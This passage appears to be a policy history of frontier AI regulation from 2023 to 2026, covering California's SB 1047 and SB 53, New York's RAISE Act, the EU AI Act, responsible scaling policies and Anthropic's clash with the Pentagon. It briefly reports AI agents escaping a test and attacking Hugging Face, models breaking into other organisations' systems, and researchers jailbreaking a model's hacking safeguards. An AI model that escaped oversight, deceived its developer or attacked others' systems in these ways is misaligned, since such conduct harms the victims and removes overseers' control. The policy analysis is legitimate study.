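The sponsors made large concessions to get this bill passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill lost its independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and its protection for whistleblowing contractors. Its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and its revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The committee called the result "very light-touch", and Anthropic supported the bill.

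SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024. The company had proposed that developers write their own protocols and have 15 days to report an incident. Under its proposal, the state would punish developers before any disaster only for failing to publish or follow their protocols, or for lying about them. But Anthropic had also wanted developers to share liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe. SB 53 has no such clause, so victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

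The former OpenAI staff who wrote the "right to warn" letter got part of what they wanted. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety staff from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous way to complain internally. It doesn't protect staff who go to the press, and it covers only people whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents. Other engineers who notice a danger have to rely on California's older, more general law.

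SB 53 changed company conduct less than its supporters hoped, partly because the main developers already had voluntary frameworks, as the bill acknowledges. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect. But a company that ignores its framework now breaks the law. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

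### A skipped test under SB 1047 and SB 53

The Midas Project's complaint resembles a hypothetical case in which a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on computing power to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The developer has promised to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. It skips the test to meet a launch date, then announces that it has followed all its safety procedures.

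| What happens next | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No harm and no imminent threat | No civil penalty for the skipped test; a court could order the company to run it | Up to $1 million for breaking the framework and up to $1 million for the false statement |
| Harm, or an imminent threat | Up to $20 million (10 per cent of the computing cost), plus damages | The same $2 million at most |
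| Harm or threat from a later violation | Up to $60 million (30 per cent), plus damages | Up to $1 million for each further violation |

SB 53 is therefore stricter in ordinary times but much weaker when something goes wrong. Its $1 million penalty is also tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, which took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Detection may matter more than the size of the fine. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit of whether the developer followed its protocol, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the report. Under SB 53, the attorney general would probably learn of the skipped test only from an employee or from a watchdog that noticed a gap in the published documents. SB 53 also lets developers decide which tests to promise, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to promise fewer next time.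 Under SB 1047, a protocol that promised too little would have counted against the developer in court.

### What the Hugging Face attack exposed

It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which began when they escaped from a test. Developers must report most incidents only if they hurt somebody or cause harm on the scale of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. The duty can also apply when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, unless the developer had set up a test to provoke that deception. SB 1047 had a broader definition of an incident, which included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed.

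OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but that August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The attack caused this change of position, and the law had little to do with it. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, which come from laws much older than SB 53.

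Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In 2026, however, he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### New York, Illinois and the auditing bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its main author, Assembly member Alex Bores, had included a ban, much like SB 1047's, on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with rules close to SB 53's. The agreement removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by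 90 percent. Safety advocates kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which SB 1047 had also contained, and a new state office to oversee developers. Illinois took up similar regulation in SB 315.

In California, supporters of outside audits tried again with two narrower bills. As first proposed, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and stay independent of the companies they audit. CBS News reported around 1 October 2026 that Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, probably these. Unlike SB 1047, neither bill as first proposed would have required developers to hire an auditor. The two bills might make a later requirement easier to pass,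 because legislators could no longer object that there were no qualified auditors.

The table compares the main laws, showing SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and RAISE as amended. All the state laws are still vulnerable to federal attempts to override them.

| Law | Covers | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million | Take reasonable care against critical harm; test, audit and be able to shut down | 10 per cent of the computing cost, then 30 per cent, only after harm or an imminent threat | Never; audits and penalties would have begun in 2026 |
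| SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Test for and reduce serious risks; report incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

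### How general-purpose models entered the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI systems by their use. It set strict rules for programs that screened job applicants and almost none for programs that recommended films. The draft did not make clear how to classify a model that could do both. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting, was among the groups that lobbied to include such models, and the member states' governments added them to their version in 2022.

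ChatGPT then made the subject hard to avoid. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on developers of large models, including risk assessments involving independent experts. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers instead regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

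Negotiators of the EU's AI Act agreed in December 2023 on two levels of regulation for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but the Commission can add smaller models or exempt larger ones.

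Safety groups can fairly claim to have raised the issue before most politicians had heard of it. But the EU would probably have regulated these models after ChatGPT anyway, and the groups failed to keep Parliament's requirement to involve independent experts. Their influence is clearer in the document that explains the duties.

### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act describes its safety duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners could comment. Bengio's group dealt with technical ways to reduce risk. The vice-chairs of the safety groups included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British AI institute, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank that Open Philanthropy has funded. People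 from the AI safety movement had rarely been so directly involved in writing rules that a regulator would use.

The Code came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, whose developers must assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and, if a model exceeds that level, reduce the risk or withhold the model. They must also give the AI Office a report on each model and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

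The code also includes concessions to developers. They set their own levels of acceptable risk and can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must prove in some other way that it obeys the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

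xAI's partial signature is the most interesting, since its tiny safety team now had to meet detailed commitments. Whether it behaved differently as a result is hard to tell, because the reports go to the AI Office and companies need to publish only summaries of them, where necessary.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Unlike the British and American testing institutes, it can demand documents, test a model itself if the documents aren't enough, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also impose substantial fines. A fine of 3 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

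The Commission must let a company respond to its findings before fining it, so a penalty could take many months. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act mostly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research can fall outside it, however capable it is. California's law is stronger here, because it requires confidential reports to the state that cover internal use.

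## 2023–2026: Company promises to pause, and how they were loosened

The safety frameworks that California and the EU now expect from AI companies began as voluntary promises. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, and most had promised to stop work on a model, or at least not release it, if they could not make it safe. Anthropic made the first promise of this kind in September 2023 and ended it in February 2026.

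### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and report the models' capabilities. They did not promise any particular action if a test went badly. Eight more companies signed the same promises that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

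*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores the companies on what they have publicly done to keep their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Apple had a year less than OpenAI to act, and a company that did the work without publicising it would also score badly. The White House could have settled such doubts by asking for progress reports, but it set up no way to monitor the companies, and the vague wording of the commitments often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

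### How a responsible scaling policy works

A group of safety researchers was meanwhile designing promises with more definite consequences. They worked at ARC Evals, the testing team of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which later became a separate organisation called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Christiano with much of the thinking and Holden Karnofsky with help on how to present it. A responsible scaling policy works in four steps:

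1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping people with a basic scientific education to make a biological weapon. This is the capability threshold.
2. It tests its models regularly, during training as well as before release, to see how close they are to the threshold.
3. It decides in advance which safeguards a model beyond the threshold would need, such as filters that block dangerous answers and enough security to stop thieves copying the weights.
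4. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training it or holds it back until they are.

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September. It defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put Anthropic's existing models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks did, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would have to make its weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal. Before the company could release it, experts would have to try and fail to get dangerous help from it.

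A company that tests only at intervals could train past a threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test whenever a model's effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for improved methods, grew fourfold. It aimed for the warning to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that narrowly avoided the warning would face its next test at no more than four times the compute, or two-thirds of the danger level. Training could then continue to 1.5 times that amount, which is the danger level, while the tests were running.

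A promise to pause works only if researchers can tell how far a model is from being dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not confidently predict that distance (Anthropic, 2026). The company had also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few companies volunteer such details, but the lapses were in the testing that was supposed to trigger the rest of the policy.

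### From one company to sixteen

METR hoped responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would satisfy both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry, since a company would stop only if its tests found something dangerous. Some readers worried that METR's post would seem to present RSPs as a good substitute for regulation or an immediate worldwide pause. In October 2023 METR revised the post in response, and in the new version it says that voluntary commitments will not be enough. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay published the same month, criticised campaigners for a pause, arguing that their demands were vague when a concrete proposal needed public support.

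OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its own policy, says its example encouraged both. This is plausible, since the three documents are similar and Anthropic's came first. But the British government was also urging companies to adopt such policies around the time of the Bletchley summit, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written policies anyway.

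On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Zhipu, from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set limits above which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

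In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, who was advising Elon Musk's xAI on safety while his group sponsored SB 1047, hoped the promise would lay the foundation for national laws. Advocates thus saw it as a step towards legislation, although they had no assurance that governments would legislate.

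### What the twelve published policies share

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025, ten months after the Seoul deadline. It includes ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The other six, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute, are missing.

| Element | Policies that include it | Policies that leave it out |
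|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that aims to draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

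Companies agreed most readily on measures they would take anyway to protect their products, and were less willing to specify when they would stop developing a model. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had promised at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control, but METR found no conditions for halting development in their policies. The table also doesn't distinguish firm rules from loose intentions, because METR recorded whether a policy covered a subject and did not check whether the company followed it.

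Most of the policies cover biological weapons and hacking, and half cover AI that speeds up AI research. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI list misalignment or loss of control as a separate category, although that danger brought many advocates into the field. Some other companies partly cover it under headings such as autonomy or self-replication. One reason few companies list it separately is that it's much harder to test whether a model would deceive its developer than to ask a biologist whether the model's instructions for a weapon would work.

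### Who can overrule OpenAI's safety advisers

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI dropped its lower ratings, "low" and "medium", because they had not affected its decisions. It had earlier released its o1 model with a "medium" rating for biological and chemical dangers.

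Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the framework's clauses by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They found that the framework requests tests for some risks but does not demand any. The Safety Advisory Group can only recommend safeguards. The chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. He also has more freedom to release a dangerous model if another developer has already done so.

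The test is severe. Coggins and his colleagues point out that the framework is only a PDF file, and every voluntary policy would fail by that standard. They also seem to be wrong about one check on the chief executive, the board committee that oversees these decisions. They describe Altman as its co-leader, but he had left it in September 2024, when Zico Kolter became its chair. Their finding about his power over the advisers still holds, because it rests on the framework's text. It matters more now that California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, since a company may be able to comply with the law while its chief executive overrules its safety staff.

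### What Anthropic promised in 2023 and in 2026

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. It loosened the policy in stages before ending the commitment. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also stopped requiring level 3 safeguards for a model able to copy itself at the level it had first worried about, and required only further study. A footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards passed a threshold or was about to. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, approves of such conditional rules in principle but calls this one a relaxation of Anthropic's commitments.

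In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time. That month it also narrowed them, so that its security no longer had to withstand attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that language.

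| Subject | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| Careless rivals | No excuse, except in an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state close to causing catastrophe | Anthropic follows its own plan and recommends stricter measures to the whole industry |
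| Future safety levels | Define level 4 before training a level 3 model, and so on | No lists of controls for future levels; a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models are safe |
| Security | Protection from criminals and terrorists at level 3, with stricter measures to follow | Level 3 protection stays; protection from hostile states becomes a recommendation |
| Assessment | Tests after every fourfold growth in effective compute and every three months | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
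| Finances | Plan so that the company can afford a pause | No such clause |

Anthropic's new promise to delay covers only "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that could help design a terrible new pathogen but couldn't speed up AI progress that much would not be covered. Anthropic also doesn't promise any delay in a close race against careless rivals, the situation that safety advocates fear most. The clause about money has become harder to restore too, since Anthropic can't cancel many of its computing contracts.

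The change to the threshold for AI research gives critics another reason for suspicion. Under the previous version, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule out that the model had. Two weeks later the third version replaced the threshold with the much higher one of doubling the pace of progress. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues.

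### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

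Anthropic's other reasons come from trying to apply the old policy. It found that models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to say whether they had crossed it. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to claim that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that they could help someone make a weapon. An extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Some safeguards were also more than any single company could put in place alone. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that the highest standard of security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

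In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI give another reason for loosening the policy. If crossing a threshold means an expensive delay, a company has an incentive to decide that it hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, has given the same reason. Williams and Freund, who had never thought a pause likely, disliked the new policy at first but came to think an honest statement was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

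Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, while a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead will attract much less attention. They worry that other companies might loosen their own promises without publishing similar reports. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should be pressing harder for regulation.

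Zvi Mowshowitz reports a harsher reaction in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and its board had to approve the change after consulting the trust, so it followed its own procedure. But a promise to stop is valuable only if it holds when stopping becomes expensive, and Anthropic changed its promise because it expected stopping to become expensive.

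METR had anticipated the problem of reckless competitors in 2023. It proposed letting a careful company continue if it had exhausted other ways to reduce the danger and told its staff, its board and the government that it was invoking the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic kept part of this idea. It must say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and the board and the trust must approve if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals to justify continuing. Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and used METR's exception openly, which would have required it to explain each decision to continue.

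### The practices that lasted

The safeguards have lasted best. To meet its level 3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It turned them on in May 2025 without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold. The third version of its responsible scaling policy keeps them, and some other companies have built similar filters. Anthropic is the main source for its own motives, but it published the requirement well before it had to meet it, which makes this the clearest case of a responsible scaling policy changing what a company did.

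Companies have also kept publishing test results, and in some ways they publish more. Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain why the benefits justify the risks, and they cover models that the company uses only internally if those models pose significant extra risks. An outsider must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need. In April 2026, however, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The company also sets itself public safety goals, which it can revise. It had met two by April, though one was only to launch some ambitious security research.

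The commitment to halt automatically based on test results has fared worst. It required tests with clear results and a company willing to act on them whatever its competitors did, and by 2026 Anthropic had publicly given up on both. That April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in August it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

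## January 2025–June 2026: Organised opposition in Washington

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it partly blamed the lack of effective regulation. By then, a loose alliance of investors, AI companies and Trump officials had spent more than a year trying to stop such regulation. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's promise lapsed, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept his terms for military use of its models.

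### What critics argued in 2023

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI start-ups, set out much of the opposition's case in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the push for AI safety to Prohibition, which sincere Baptists demanded and bootleggers profited from. In his comparison, safety advocates were the Baptists, and the bootleggers were heads of large AI companies who would welcome licensing because it would keep out smaller competitors. He also predicted that anyone with the power to make AI "safe" would use it to control what AI could say, as he thought had happened on social media. Andrew Ng, who later opposed SB 1047, accused big companies in 2023 of stoking fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt their open-source rivals.

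The comparison with Prohibition is about motives and doesn't settle whether the danger is real. The prediction about competition is easier to check. The licensing agency that Sam Altman requested in 2023 fits that prediction fairly well, but SB 53 fits it badly because it exempts start-ups from its heaviest duties.

### Federal orders and state laws

Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Advocates lost the legal requirement that companies tell the government about their largest models. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but never finished them. Trump's AI plan, published in July 2025, attacked "onerous" regulation but kept part of the advocates'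 research agenda. It told the government to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling them.

The next fight was over federal preemption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have done this for ten years. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but their clauses must concern money, so Senator Ted Cruz made the clause a condition on broadband grants. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. Safety groups lobbied against the clause, and Dario Amodei criticised it in the New York Times.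 But Republican governors, state attorneys general and children's groups also opposed it, and they probably had more influence on Republican senators.

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a charge repeated in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the technology. Sacks also called the company principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had praised much of Trump's AI plan. Sacks overstated Anthropic's role, since state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from faked images to hiring, and Anthropic had helped to weaken SB 1047.

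OpenAI used its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit to investigate its critics. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena for documents to the home of Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was the top lawyer at Encode, formerly Encode Justice. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding Encode, which had opposed OpenAI's restructuring in a brief filed in the case. It also asked for Calvin's private messages about SB 53. Several other non-profits received subpoenas, including the Midas Project, whose founder said the dispute made it hard for the group to get insurance.

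Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, replied that a group that joins a lawsuit should expect questions about who funds it. That justifies OpenAI's questions to Encode about Musk, but not its questions about SB 53, a California bill that became law in September 2025. OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk funded Encode. Joshua Achiam, then head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

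The same summer, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and the main author of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

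Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025 to attach it to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and threatened to withhold those states' broadband money. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court or Congress overrode them. New York's governor signed the weakened RAISE Act later that month.

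### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the military used Claude.

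In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

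At their meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military. If Anthropic didn't accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits, a threat that implied the military needed Claude.

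Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The label is meant mainly for suppliers that might let an enemy spy or commit sabotage, and officials had not publicly applied it to an American company before. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that night. Amodei kept control over the terms on which Anthropic sold Claude, but the Pentagon could still buy similar models elsewhere.

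### Two courts, two answers

Two different laws allow the label, and the Pentagon used both, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could secretly reach into Claude after the military had installed it, which the government had since dropped. The remaining justification was distrust of the company, based partly on its criticism of the Pentagon in the press. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She pointed out that they had kept negotiating after the ban and had told the company "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting it of sabotage.

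The ruling did not remove the other label, and on 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the case turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered lawful and necessary. The majority relied partly on past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the label "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

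The majority's reasoning could apply to any company that trains a model to refuse requests, and every large developer does. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands. But the judges had identified a real problem for safety advocates, which is that a general may see a model's refusal of a dangerous request as a defect when advocates regard it as a success.

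The surviving label bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but not from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Anthropic also has unusually broad support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and several trade groups for large technology companies.

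### The June 2026 export restriction

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against hacking. Amazon's researchers then got Fable to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

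The next evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan describes this as the first time the American government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in wide public use.

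Officials said they had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Someone close to Anthropic told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the company had received no details and had never refused a fix. Both sides agree that Amodei considered the flaw minor, and the technical evidence mostly supports him. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same attack code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the ban, and the government has published no evidence against the company's account.

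The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, nearly three weeks after the ban. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

An administration official said that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the matter who called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Andreessen had warned against licensing in 2023, and an administration he supported had now created something like it in a private letter. No statute set out the test a model had to pass or a way to appeal. In its *Statement on the US government directive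 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

### The opponents' case in 2026

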